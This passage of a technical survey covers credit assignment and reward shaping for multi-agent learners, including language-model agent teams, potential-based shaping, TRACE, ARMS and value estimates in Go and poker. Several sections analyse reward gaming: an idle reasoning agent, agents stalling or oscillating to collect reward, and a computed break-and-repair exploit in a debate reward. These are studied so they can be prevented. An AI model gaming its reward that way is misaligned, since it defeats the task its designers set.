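Some loss of precision under a team score is understandable, because adding a claim raises the expected F1 whenever its chance of being right is above half the current F1. That threshold is only about 5% for the untrained four-agent team. But with eight agents, training on the shared score also lowered F1. Shapley credit avoided this, although it raised F1 by only 0.6 points over the untrained team of eight. He and colleagues also mixed in some of the team score and passed part of each agent's credit to teammates whose messages it cited, so the improvement may not come from Shapley division alone.

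*Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) also reports experiments with a planner that assigns searches to worker agents. It describes its credit as Shapley-based, but it calculates a worker's credit as the team's result minus the result with that worker's contribution hidden. That is a difference reward, with all the problems of removing an agent. Accuracy on a set of 200 questions rose from 47.0% to 50.8%, which is a small gain given that each score has a sampling error of about 3.5 points. The time per training batch roughly doubled, from 684 to 1,345 seconds, but the trained team used about 9% fewer tokens.

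Yang, Mallick and colleagues (2025) propose a framework in *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* but report no experiments. They propose replaying a run up to the first turn of the agent being left out, then having a fixed stand-in take that agent's place while the others write new messages. Duplicated work can earn half the gain, as the two-agent case above shows, although they expect it to earn almost nothing.

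One experiment in *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) compares exact Shapley values with an attribution method that needs less computation, in a three-agent medical workflow. The agents work independently, so the experiment leaves out the interactions that make credit hard to divide. *MARS-RA* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), tested on teams of simulated robots, uses a multimodal model to judge which of two robots contributed more. These judgements approximate Shapley values only if the model already ranks the robots by those values.

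### Separate averages for separate roles

Agents in different roles can also need different baselines. Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *MARSHAL*, trained a 4-billion-parameter language model to play two-player games against itself. Their method uses sampled returns and no learned critic. For each turn k, it adds up all the rewards from that turn to the end of the game, and then subtracts the average of these returns for the same role p:

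A = Rₖ − mean(Rᵖ)

This is GAE with λ at 1, no discounting, and one average per role in place of a critic's values.

It matters whether rewards are centred before or after they are added up. Suppose episodes last three turns and end with a payoff of 1 in 60% of cases, so the average reward per turn is 0.2. Subtracting 0.2 from each reward and then adding up the rewards from each turn onward gives the turns of a successful episode scores of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. The last turn gets twice the credit of the first for no good reason. Adding up first gives each turn a return of 1, and subtracting the average return of 0.6 leaves 0.4 for all three.

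Pooling the roles distorts the scores in a similar way. Suppose the first player in a game wins 60% of the time, draws 20% and loses 20%. With +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, the first player averages +0.4 and the second −0.4, so the pooled average is 0. Measured against that average, a draw scores 0 for both players, although it is a poor result for the first and a good one for the second. The first player's moves score +0.4 on average, whether or not they were good.

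In a plain policy gradient, this offset cancels out over many games, like any other error in a baseline. But it raises the first player's average squared score from 0.64 to 0.80, and the noise by about a quarter.

Yuan and colleagues tested the two changes by removing them one at a time. The scores are normalised game returns, with the first player's before the slash and the second player's after it:

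| Trained on | Tested on | Full method | One score for all turns | Roles pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | Tic-tac-toe | 75.3 / 32.1 | 74.6 / 24.2 | 82.7 / 31.2 |
| Tic-tac-toe | Connect Four | 30.7 / 14.9 | 26.8 / 12.3 | 25.4 / 10.5 |
| Tic-tac-toe | Leduc Hold'em | 58.4 / 27.7 | 48.3 / 41.3 | 51.0 / 49.9 |
| Kuhn poker | Kuhn poker | 79.0 / 22.5 | 92.5 / 21.0 | 75.4 / 19.6 |
| Kuhn poker | Leduc Hold'em | 63.9 / 62.1 | 32.3 / 31.2 | 35.7 / 21.5 |
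| Mini Hanabi | Mini Hanabi | 55.6 | 53.2 | 52.5 |
| Mini Hanabi | Simple Hanabi | 33.9 | 30.7 | 32.1 |

Most scores fell when a component was removed, and the largest drops came when the agent trained on Kuhn poker played a harder poker game. Pooling the roles did little harm in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which both players have similar returns, which fits the explanation above. But some scores rose, including the first player's in tic-tac-toe and Kuhn poker. These results are too mixed to support Yuan and colleagues' claim that both components are essential.

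Role-specific averages also don't solve the problem that when two agents share a payoff, an agent that does nothing gets the same return as a partner that does all the work.

### Requirements and signs of wrong credit

The methods differ mainly in how they find out what would have happened otherwise:

| Method | What it needs | Extra cost | A sign of wrong credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared score | Nothing further | None | An agent's scores depend mostly on its teammates' actions |
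| Difference reward | A simulator or replay, and a default action | One run per agent | An agent's credit changes sign with the choice of default |
| COMA | A critic for joint actions, and a short list of actions | Critic training, but no playthroughs | The critic and real replays rank actions differently |
| C3 | A complete record from which to restart | Several continuations per message | Two halves of the continuations give different rankings |
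| Shapley value | A result for every group of agents | Up to 2ⁿ group results | Shares change greatly with the stand-in for absent agents |
| MARSHAL | Sampled returns and role labels | None | An idle agent scores as well as its partner |

An idle agent is easy to miss because the team's score can still rise. If the proposer improves enough to raise the pass rate from 50% to 70%, a checker that has stopped reading drafts still gets higher rewards than before.

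*Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) examines a pair of language-model agents, one that planned and one that carried out the reasoning. During training, every turn in an episode received the same score. Afterwards, the reasoning agent often left its message blank or copied the planner, and accuracy on a mathematics test fell from 75.0% to 74.4%.

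The idling came partly from a formula that divided each episode's update by its number of turns. With equal payoffs, a turn in a two-turn episode counted twice as much as one in a four-turn episode, and episodes with an idle agent tended to be shorter. Removing the division reduced the idling but did not end it. The full remedy, which also rewarded influential messages and let the reasoning agent discard its earlier work and restart, reached 78.4%.

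Zhang and colleagues measured a message's influence by hiding it from the model and recording how much the probabilities of the next message changed. They call the version used in training Shapley-inspired because it averages over similar messages, but it does not divide the team's payoff. It also cannot distinguish helpful messages from harmful ones, since a misleading message may have great influence.

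A more direct test is to replace one agent with a stand-in on new tasks and see how far the pass rate falls. If replacing the checker used to lower the pass rate by 20 percentage points and now lowers it by 1, the checker has probably stopped contributing. An earlier saved version of the checker makes a better stand-in than a blank message, because the other agents have learned to work with it. A small drop can also mean that two agents duplicate each other's work, so it is worth replacing both at once before concluding that either is idle.

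## Rewarding changes in value without changing the game

A designer can also give agents value estimates as rewards, in addition to the final payoff. This is a form of reward shaping, which means adding rewards to guide learning. As the earlier stalling example showed, agents rewarded with raw values can collect more reward by prolonging the work than by finishing it. Rewarding changes in value instead removes this problem under certain conditions, but several recent methods meet only some of those conditions.

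### What raw values encourage

Suppose the reward for each turn is the critic's value for the position at the start of that turn. In the four-turn episode that passed, the values were 0.5, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.8, so the agents receive 2.3 for the turns plus 1 for the pass, a total of 3.3. In another episode, they take eight turns, the value stays at 0.6 throughout, and the work fails the tests. They receive 8 × 0.6 = 4.8, so training favours the failed episode over the one that passed.

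A larger reward for passing helps only if failed episodes are short enough. If the reward were 3 instead of 1, the successful episode would have the higher total, at 5.3, but a failed episode with twelve turns at 0.6 each would total 7.2. Without discounting or a limit on the number of turns, no fixed reward is large enough.

In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm trained a simulated bicycle to ride to a goal, with extra reward for moving towards it. According to Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2024) in *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*, the bicycle rode in small circles, which earned unlimited reward without ever reaching the goal. A circle ends where it began, so riding one earns a net reward only if the reward for approaching the goal is larger than the penalty for moving away.

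### Paying for the difference

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced well-known failures of reward shaping to this kind of imbalance and proposed a remedy. The designer chooses any function Φ of the position, called a potential, and adds the following reward at each step:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over an episode of N steps, the discounted additions come to

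[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

Every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. If the potential is zero at the end, only −Φ(s₀) remains. No action can change where the episode began, so every policy loses the same amount and their order stays the same. The same holds from any later position:

Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s)

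All the actions available at s lose Φ(s), so the best action is still the best.

The table uses the critic's values as the potential for the episode that passed, without discounting:

| Turn | Agent | Raw value | Change in potential | Payoff | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Proposer | 0.5 | +0.1 | 0 | +0.1 |
| 2 | Checker | 0.6 | −0.2 | 0 | −0.2 |
| 3 | Proposer | 0.4 | +0.4 | 0 | +0.4 |
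| 4 | Checker | 0.8 | −0.8 | 1 | +0.2 |
| Total | | 2.3 | −0.5 | 1 | +0.5 |

In the eight-turn failure, the potential stays at 0.6 for seven turns and then drops to zero, so the total is −0.6, which is now lower than the successful episode's total.

The shaped rewards in the last column are the one-step errors that generalized advantage estimation adds up. Adding them from each turn to the end gives 0.5, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.2, which are the scores the critic produced as a baseline. Rewarding changes in the critic's value is therefore another way of subtracting a baseline if training uses full returns.

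Shaping can have a larger effect on agents that bootstrap, because their estimates contain no information about later payoffs at first. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (2003) that a learner with shaping makes the same updates as one without shaping whose initial action values come from the potential. A good potential gives the learner with shaping a head start. According to Forbes and colleagues, Ng and colleagues suggested using the position's value under the best policy as the potential, where the designer knows that value, and found that this sped up learning in a grid world.

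The potential does not have to be accurate. Even if the agents learn to make the critic overestimate value, the resulting increase in potential disappears by the end of the episode.

*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* also proves that the form is necessary. Any other change, except multiplying all rewards by a positive number, can make a worse policy optimal in some environment. A designer who knows the environment can safely use a wider range of changes, and *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) characterises all those that preserve the best policies in a given task.

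### Why the equilibria survive

With several agents, shaping needs to preserve the Nash equilibria. Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2011) proved in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* that it preserves them, even if each agent i has its own potential Φᵢ. Every equilibrium of the original game is an equilibrium of the shaped game, and vice versa.

The idea is to hold everyone else's policy fixed. Agent i then faces an ordinary single-agent problem, in which shaping lowers the value of every policy it could adopt by the same amount:

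V′ᵢ(s; πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) = Vᵢ(s; πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) − Φᵢ(s)

The Nash condition compares agent i's policies at the same position, so subtracting Φᵢ(s) from both sides does not affect whether it holds. This applies to each agent separately, so agents can have different potentials. A zero-sum game therefore keeps the same equilibria even if the shaped rewards no longer add up to zero.

Lu and colleagues prove this result using action values. They subtract Φᵢ(s) from both sides of the equilibrium condition and show that Qᵢ − Φᵢ satisfies the equations that define action values in the shaped game. In 2011, while Lu and colleagues' paper was under review, Devlin and Kudenko published a proof that potential-based shaping preserves equilibria. As a converse, Lu and colleagues prove that if the added reward does not have this form, there may be a game whose shaped version has an equilibrium that the original lacks.

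One way to break the guarantee is to pay each agent only for changes on its own turns. Suppose the proposer can hand over a clear draft or a confusing one, and the critic values both at 0.6. The checker leaves the clear draft alone, and the proposer then improves it to 0.8. The checker damages the confusing draft, lowering its value to 0.3, and the proposer brings it back up to 0.7. If the final values of 0.8 and 0.7 are the true chances of passing, the proposer's average totals are:

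| Draft | Changes on the proposer's own turns | Chance of passing | Total, own turns only | Total, all turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.1 + 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.1 | 0.3 |
| Confusing | 0.1 + 0.4 | 0.7 | 1.2 | 0.2 |

If the proposer receives only the changes in value on its own turns, it does better with the confusing draft, because it gets credit for repairing the checker's damage but loses nothing when the damage occurs. If it receives the changes on every turn, including the return to zero at the end, its total reward is the chance of passing minus the opening value of 0.5, and the clear draft is better.

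### Conditions for the guarantee

Shaping and learning must use the same discount factor. Suppose learning uses a γ of 0.95, but the shaping reward is the undiscounted change in potential. The critic values a finished draft at 0.9, but such a draft passes only 80% of the time. Submitting it now earns 0.8 − 0.9 = −0.1 on average. Waiting one turn and then submitting earns 0 + 0.95 × (−0.1) = −0.095, which is slightly better, and never submitting earns 0, which is best. If the shaping reward also uses a γ of 0.95, each turn of waiting earns −0.045, and submitting at once is best.

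In *SAT-MARL*, Ritz, Phan and colleagues (2020) trained up to eight agents in a simulated factory. Most of their experiments used a discount of 1 for shaping and 0.95 for learning, a mismatch they judged to have a negligible practical effect. This is weak evidence that a mismatch is safe. Their changes in potential replaced the original reward instead of adding to it, so there was no original game to preserve, and their experiment with matching discounts used a different version of the task.

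The potential must be zero when the episode ends. Otherwise the term γᴺΦ(s_N) remains, and the agents can influence it through the state they finish in. For example, one final draft looks convincing and has a potential of 0.9 but passes only half the time, while a plainer draft has a potential of 0.5 and passes 80% of the time. With the final potential included, the convincing draft scores 0.5 + 0.9 = 1.4 and the plain one 0.8 + 0.5 = 1.3, before subtracting the same opening value from both. Forbes and colleagues describe Grześ's 2017 solution, which sets the potential to zero at the last step, however and whenever the episode ends. The shaping rewards then add up to the same total for every policy, so they cannot replace a real reward.

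A potential may change during training, as a learned critic does. According to Forbes and colleagues, Devlin and Kudenko proved in 2012 that such changes preserve both a single agent's best policies and the Nash equilibria if the reward has the form

F = γΦ(s′, t′) − Φ(s, t)

where t and t′ are the times at which the agents reach the two positions. In practice, the number that training subtracts when the agents leave a position must be the one it used when they arrived. If the critic's value for a position falls from 0.6 to 0.5 between those two calculations, the agents keep 0.1 that should have cancelled. Scoring each episode from start to finish with one saved copy of the critic avoids this.

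The potential should also depend on the position, not on the action the agent is about to take. If it depends on the action too, the additions cancel to −Φ(s₀, a₀), which penalises first actions with high potential. Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan showed in 2003 that the learner can correct this by adding the potential back to its action values. A scorer would need this correction if it rated proposed messages, but not if it rated the transcript after each message.

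The guarantee holds only for agents that maximise the whole return. Suppose reorganising a program lowers its value from 0.6 to 0.5, but lets the next turn raise it to 0.9. The change over both turns is +0.3, but an agent trained only on each turn's change gets −0.1 for reorganising and learns to avoid it. Training on single changes is safe only when the potential equals the true value under the agents' current policies, so it has the same problems as bootstrapping from a wrong or outdated critic.

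### Which equilibrium the agents reach

Preserving the set of equilibria does not determine which one the agents will learn. In the notation example, there is one equilibrium where both agents use notation A, worth 0.9, and another where both use notation B, worth 0.6. Suppose the agents choose their notations at the same time and need another turn to finish the work. A poorly chosen potential is 0.3 when both have chosen A, 0.7 when both have chosen B, and 0 when their choices differ. Shaping with this potential still preserves both equilibria.

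Early in training, agents that bootstrap know nothing yet about the later turn, so their scores for the choice of notation come almost entirely from the potential. Against a partner that chooses at random, the average scores are:

| Potential | Notation A | Notation B | Agents move towards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 for both on A, 0.7 for both on B | 0.15 | 0.35 | B |
| 0.9 for both on A, 0.6 for both on B | 0.45 | 0.30 | A |

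If the poor potential brings both agents to B before their estimates improve, they will probably stay there, because by then each will have learned that switching alone reduces the chance of passing to zero. Agents that learn from full returns would average 0.45 for A and 0.30 for B under either potential (leaving out the constant for the opening position), because the added rewards cancel.

Ritz and colleagues, summarising research by Devlin and others, similarly report that this kind of shaping leaves the Nash equilibria unchanged but can improve or worsen performance, depending on the task and the heuristic the potential is based on.

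Removing the shaping reward later may not help either. PIES, a method from Forbes and colleagues, gradually reduces a shaping reward to zero so that the agent finishes training on the original reward. This restores the original game, but if the agents have already settled on notation B, none of them has a reason to switch alone.

### TRACE and progress towards a known answer

Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, applied the idea to single agents that search through documents over as many as 60 tool calls. Their measure of progress needs no trained critic. After each call, a frozen copy of the starting model reads the transcript so far and gives the average log-probability of the words in the correct answer. The remaining gap, d, is the negative of that average plus 0.1. The value after k calls is

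V(S_k) = log(d₀ / d_k)

and the credit for the next call is the change in value:

δ_k = V(S_{k+1}) − V(S_k) = log(d_k / d_{k+1})

A call that halves the gap earns log 2, or about 0.69, and a call that adds nothing useful earns zero. The credits for T calls add up to log(d₀ / d_T), where d₀ is the gap before the first call and d_T is the gap after the last, so an agent cannot raise the total by adding pointless searches.

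The full method differs from potential-based shaping in two ways. The value does not return to zero at the end, so a transcript that makes the right answer predictable earns credit even if the agent then answers wrongly. TRACE also averages the credit for each call with the credits for the next two, using weights of 1, 0.8 and 0.64. Tao and colleagues acknowledge that this averaging gives up exact cancellation, but they use it because a search may only find a link, while the evidence appears when the agent opens the page. Calls close to the end also receive part of the final result, and training adds 0.2 times the step credit to the usual GRPO advantage.

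One of their example episodes shows the cost of averaging. The agent's fourth call made the answer slightly less predictable, with a credit of −0.14. The next two calls had credits of 0.43 and 5.44, the second of them for a reworded search that found the answer. The averaged credit for the fourth call is therefore

(−0.14 + 0.8 × 0.43 + 0.64 × 5.44) / 2.44 = 1.51

which strongly encourages a call that contributed nothing by this measure.

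Even so, TRACE beat training on the final result alone. The scores below are percentages on BrowseComp-Plus, a search test with a fixed set of documents, and averages over that test and three others that used the open web:

| Model and test | Untrained | GRPO | TRACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters, BrowseComp-Plus | 7.2 | 30.0 | 35.6 |
| 4 billion parameters, average of four | 13.4 | 29.5 | 34.0 |
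| 30 billion parameters, BrowseComp-Plus | 8.4 | 36.4 | 42.6 |
| 30 billion parameters, average of four | 16.7 | 32.5 | 38.1 |

The improvement probably came more from adjusting each credit for the remaining gap than from cancellation. Tao and colleagues tried three versions of the step credit with the smaller model. Raw changes in log-probability, which cancel, scored 32.4%. Dividing each change by the remaining gap, which stops the credits from cancelling, scored 34.6%. The log-ratio version, which both cancels and adjusts for the gap, scored 35.5%. Each result comes from one training run, so the 0.9-point difference between the last two versions may be chance. The number of calls in the average also mattered, and the longest window they tried scored 28.9%, below GRPO.

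TRACE needs a short, known answer, and Tao and colleagues doubt that the same measure would work for a long program or an open-ended request. They did not test TRACE with several learning agents. A frozen model would help in that setting by keeping the potential fixed as the agents learned. But the potential would measure how predictable the answer is, not the chance that the current team will find it.

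### ARMS and rewards learned from rankings

*ARMS* (Abboud and Gal, 2026) replaces the original reward with a learned one that is not potential-based. The method alternates between training the agents on the current learned reward and updating that reward. In the update, a network compares pairs of short recorded segments and adjusts the learned reward so that the segment with the higher original reward also gets the higher learned total. All the agents share the network, which gives each one a reward based on its own observation and action.

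The method relies on a different theorem, which applies when nothing in the environment is random. Suppose the learned reward ranks each agent's possible episodes in the same order as the original reward, whatever fixed policies the other agents follow. Then each agent's best responses stay the same, and so do the Nash equilibria.

This argument fails when outcomes depend on chance. Suppose three outcomes are worth 0, 0.5 and 1, and the learned reward changes these values to 0, 0.9 and 1, which keeps their order. An action that leads to the best outcome 60% of the time and to the worst otherwise is worth 0.6 under both rewards. An action that always leads to the middle outcome is worth 0.5 under the original reward but 0.9 under the learned one, so the best choice changes. Other agents that act at random introduce chance even if the environment has none. Potential-based shaping avoids this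 problem because its additions cancel in every episode. ARMS also learns the ranking only approximately, from a limited sample of segments, so the theorem motivates the method but does not guarantee its results.

Abboud and Gal tested ARMS on 8, 16 and 32 agents that had to reach a series of goals on a 20 × 20 grid without blocking one another. Agents earned 0.01 for each step onto a marked path towards the goal, but received this reward only every 20 steps. Abboud and Gal compared ARMS with potential-based shaping that used the straight grid distance to the goal as the potential, which ignores the obstacles on 30% of the map. The results below are for agents with separate critics. The reward columns show the original reward in runs with little exploration.

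| Agents | Reward, no shaping | Reward, distance potential | Reward, ARMS | ARMS goals per step, little exploration | ARMS goals per step, more exploration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1,115 | 1,414 | 2,117 | 0.002 | 0.034 |
| 16 | 1,213 | 1,307 | 2,156 | 0.002 | 0.031 |
| 32 | 1,023 | 1,077 | 2,072 | 0.010 | 0.118 |

ARMS collected far more reward than the other methods, yet its agents reached almost no goals. Sixteen agents together reached 0.002 goals per step, or about one goal in every two episodes of 256 steps. Many moved back and forth, which earned the path reward on every other step. Like the bicycle that rode in circles, they collected reward without making progress, but here the fault was in the environment's own reward, so even a shaping method that perfectly preserved the best policies would have preserved this behavior.

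More exploration raised the goal rate to about eight per episode for sixteen agents. In tests on 50 new maps, agents trained this way also collided less. With 32 agents, ARMS had 4.3 collisions per step, against 6.6 for the distance potential and 7.8 without shaping. This suggests that the agents learned some coordination from the learned reward. However, Abboud and Gal give goal rates only for ARMS, so it is unclear whether its agents reached more goals than those trained with the distance potential.

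### Auditing a debate reward

Designers often write step rewards by hand. A simple way to check them is to add up the rewards along two routes that reach the same end. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Solo and Consistency*, provide a useful case. Three language models answer a question and exchange messages over three rounds, while a separate policy decides which earlier messages each model receives. Only this policy learns. For each decision, it receives a reward that depends on whether the model's answer was right before and after:

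| Answer before and after | Message kept | Message removed |
|---|---|---|
| Right, stays right | k × a | a |
| Right, becomes wrong | −2a | – |
| Wrong, becomes right | +2a | – |
| Wrong, stays wrong | −a/2 | −a/2 |

The stake a is 1 for the first set of decisions and 1.5 for the second, because later answers are closer to the final result. In the main experiments, k is 1.

Since the stakes grow, the policy might earn more by breaking a right answer early and repairing it later than by leaving it alone. The following check is a calculation from the table, and Ye and colleagues report no such behaviour. Let a₁ be the earlier stake and a₂ the later one. Over one decision in each round, keeping the answer right earns a₁ + a₂, while breaking and then repairing it earns −2a₁ + 2a₂. The second total is larger if

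a₂ > 3a₁

| Earlier stake | Later stake | Keep the right answer | Break it, then repair it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 | 4 | 5 | 6 |

The published stakes are well below the threshold. Ye and colleagues also discount rewards from later rounds by a factor β, which raises the threshold to 3a₁/β. However, postponing a repair becomes profitable at a lower value of a₂. Repairing a wrong answer at the last decision of the earlier round and keeping it right at the next decision earns 2a₁ + a₂. Leaving it wrong for one more decision and then repairing it earns −a₁/2 + 2a₂, which is higher if a₂ exceeds 2.5a₁ (without discounting).

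The problem comes from combining two kinds of reward. The rewards of +2a and −2a behave like changes in a potential that is 2a for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, while the reward of a for staying right is given directly for holding a good position. This direct reward cannot cause stalling here because the number of decisions is fixed, but it does not grow enough to match a large increase in the stake. A potential-based version would instead give 2(a₂ − a₁) for an answer that stays right when the stake rises from a₁ to a₂. Breaking and repairing the answer would earn the same total, and after the potential returned to zero at the end, only a reward for the final answer would distinguish policies.

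The growing stakes may not be worth the risk. On a set of hard mathematics problems, accuracy was 65.2% with growing stakes and 64.7% with a constant stake, with standard deviations of 3.4 and 1.9 points, respectively. Changing the raw reward had a much clearer effect. When Ye and colleagues changed *k* from 1 to −1, keeping a message reduced the policy's reward by *a* whenever the answer was already right, while removing it still added *a*. The policy then kept about 7 of 18 messages instead of 16, and accuracy fell to 60.0%.

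## Stopping play early and scoring the position reached

Value estimates save the most computation when they replace the rest of an episode. The agents play a few moves and stop, and an estimate of the position they reached is used as the result. In the branching scheme described earlier, two agents that sample four responses per turn need 680 model calls for a four-turn task and about 2.8 million for a ten-turn task. If they stop after two turns and a critic scores the 16 positions reached, either task takes 40 model calls and 16 evaluations.

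An episode that stops early has no final result to learn from, whereas bootstrapping inside a policy gradient can still give the final result some weight. The harm from stopping early depends on how wrong the estimate of the position is and on whether any information is hidden from the players. With hidden information, even a perfectly accurate estimate can lead to a bad strategy.

### AlphaGo and the cost of playing to the end

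A Go position offers about 250 legal moves and a game lasts about 150 moves, so no program can search every continuation. The strongest programs before 2016 evaluated a position by playing many quick games from it to the end and averaging the results. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes AlphaGo, which includes a network trained to predict the winner from the board position.

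"Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search" describes a value network trained on 30 million positions, each from a different game of self-play, because successive positions in one game are nearly identical and share a single result. When trained on complete human games, the network memorised the results. Its mean squared error was 0.19 on the training games and 0.37 on new ones. With one position per game, the two errors were 0.226 and 0.234.

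One evaluation by this value network approached the accuracy of averaging 100 full playthroughs by AlphaGo's strongest policy network, and took 15,000 times less computation. That figure covers only scoring a position, not playing the 30 million games that supplied the training data. The reduction was also large partly because a policy network takes 3 milliseconds to choose a move. For playthroughs during its search, AlphaGo used a much simpler policy that took 2 microseconds. The value network was more accurate than those faster playthroughs too, but the reduction in computation was far smaller.

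AlphaGo used both. It scored each position at the edge of its search as

(1 − λ)v + λz

where v is the network's estimate and z is the result of one fast playthrough. With λ at 0.5, AlphaGo won at least 95% of its games against the versions that used only one of the two. Silver and colleagues suggest that the two complement each other, since the network approximates the results of strong play while the playthroughs give exact results of weaker play.

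AlphaGo Zero, the 2017 successor to AlphaGo, dropped playthroughs from the search and scored positions with its network alone. It still played its training games to the end and learned from who won. Schmid (2021), in *Search in Imperfect Information Games*, describes the later systems AlphaZero, which also mastered chess and shogi, and MuZero, which also learned the rules.

### How small errors add up

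Let V*(s) be the value of a position under the best possible policy, and suppose that an estimate of it is never wrong by more than ε. An agent looks one move ahead and picks the action with the highest r + γV(s′), using the estimate for V. The estimate can make a bad action look better by at most γε and the best action look worse by at most γε, so one choice costs at most 2γε. The agent may make the same kind of mistake at every later step, with each loss discounted once more, so the total loss is at most

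2γε(1 + γ + γ² + …) = 2γε / (1 − γ)

If the agent searches d moves ahead before using the estimate, the first γ in the numerator becomes γᵈ. The table shows the largest possible loss when the estimate is wrong by at most 0.01:

| Discount γ | One move ahead | Ten moves ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.07 |
| 0.99 | 1.98 | 1.81 |

When a task is scored 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, a bound of 1.98 on the loss is uninformative because the loss can't exceed 1, even though the estimate is never off by more than one percentage point (ε = 0.01). Without discounting, the bound for a task with H decisions is 2εH, or 1.28 for 64 decisions.

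Actual losses are usually much smaller than the bound, which is reached only if the estimate overrates a worse action and underrates the best one by the full ε at every decision. An estimate that is too high by the same amount everywhere does no harm, because the ranking of the actions stays the same (assuming the episode doesn't end in the meantime). Searching deeper also tends to help more than the table suggests, though Schmid notes that this isn't guaranteed with approximate values.

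### What changes when the players are opponents

In a two-player zero-sum game, V* is the equilibrium value. Suppose that at every position a player chooses the move with the highest estimated score against the opponent's best reply. If both players move at once, this choice is generally a random mixture of moves. By the same argument, the player's payoff then falls short of the equilibrium value by at most 2γε/(1 − γ), whatever the opponent does. When the players take turns, only the player's own moves can add to the loss, which roughly halves the bound.

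The result therefore limits exploitability, which is how much a best-responding opponent can gain compared with equilibrium play. But it requires an estimate of the equilibrium value, whereas a critic trained on self-play estimates the value under the current policies. Suppose a move sets a trap that the current opponent falls into 90% of the time. With payoffs of 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, the critic correctly values the move at 0.8 under the current policies. If an opponent who spots the trap always wins, the equilibrium value is −1, so the critic's estimate of it is off by 1.8.

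Silver and colleagues acknowledge that they would ideally have used the value under perfect play, but they used the value under their strongest policy instead. This works well enough in Go because both players can see the whole board, and the value under the policies approaches the equilibrium value as the policies improve.

### Rock-paper-scissors with double stakes

Hidden information breaks the method even when the estimate is exactly right. Brown, Sandholm and Amos (2018), in *Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games*, show this with a version of rock-paper-scissors in which any round involving scissors counts double. The first player chooses a move and keeps it hidden, and then the second player chooses. The first player's payoffs are:

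| First player's move | Against rock | Against paper | Against scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −1 | +2 |
| Paper | +1 | 0 | −2 |
| Scissors | −2 | +2 | 0 |

In equilibrium, both players choose rock 40% of the time, paper 40% and scissors 20%. Against this mixture, rock earns the first player −0.4 + 0.4 = 0, paper earns 0.4 − 0.4 = 0, and scissors earns −0.8 + 0.8 = 0.

Now suppose the first player's search stops after the hidden move and scores the three positions with their equilibrium values. All three scores are 0, so every mixture looks equally good:

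| First player's mixture | Value according to the search | Payoff against the best reply |
|---|---|---|
| 40% rock, 40% paper, 20% scissors | 0 | 0 |
| One third each | 0 | −0.33 |
| Always rock | 0 | −1 |
| Always scissors | 0 | −2 |

The scores are correct, but the search cannot use them to find the right mixture. Each position is worth 0 only as long as the second player keeps to 40/40/20, and a second player who noticed that the first always picked rock would switch to paper. The value of a position here depends on how often the players might have reached a different one, because the second player cannot tell the three positions apart and has to choose one reply for all of them. In chess, the value of a position under best play doesn't depend on this.

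The same problem makes most ordinary critics unsuitable for this purpose. *Look-ahead Reasoning with a Learned Model in Imperfect Information Games* (2025) points out that the value function from one well-known self-play method cannot be used to score positions in a look-ahead search, because it doesn't take the players' beliefs into account.

### Values that depend on the players' possible hands

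One fix is for the value function to take both the public position and the probability of each hidden state that either player could be in, given how both have played so far. It then returns a separate value for each hidden state.

In the rock-paper-scissors example, the input is the first player's mixture. If the mixture is one third each, the best reply is rock, and the function returns 0 for rock, +1 for paper and −2 for scissors. These values favour playing more paper and less scissors. If the search moves all the way to paper, the best reply becomes scissors and the values change to +2 for rock, −2 for paper and 0 for scissors, which favours rock. A standard procedure called counterfactual regret minimization (CFR) repeats such adjustments many times, moving towards the actions that would have done better so far. The average of its mixtures approaches 40% rock, 40% paper and 20% scissors.

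*DeepStack* (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017) used this approach for two-player no-limit Texas hold'em poker, which has more than 10¹⁶⁰ decision points. Its network takes the size of the pot, the public cards and the probabilities of both players' possible hands, and returns a value for each hand. The search queries the network again at every CFR iteration because each iteration changes the probabilities. Stopping after four actions leaves at most 10¹⁷ decision points, and considering only a few bet sizes reduces this to about 10⁷, a game that a single graphics card could solve in under five seconds.

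The network learned from 10 million randomly generated situations after the fourth public card, each solved to the end of the game with a few bet sizes. A second network learned from 1 million situations after the third public card, where the first network scored the positions at which the solver stopped. Errors in the first network could therefore carry over into the second.

Moravčík and colleagues proved that if the value function's error is less than ε and each search runs T iterations of CFR, the exploitability of the resulting strategy is less than

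k₁ε + k₂/√T

where k₁ and k₂ are constants that depend on the game. Running four times as many iterations halves the second term but leaves the first unchanged. (Schmid, one of DeepStack's developers, later printed the second term as k₂√T. This must be a misprint, because the bound would then get worse with more computation.) The guarantee doesn't cover DeepStack as it actually played, since considering only a few bet sizes breaks the theorem's assumptions.

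Schmid shows the effect of the first term in two small games, a simplified poker and a chase on a graph. The searches looked one step ahead and used value functions of varying accuracy. More iterations reduced exploitability at first, but it then levelled off, and only a more accurate value function reduced it further.

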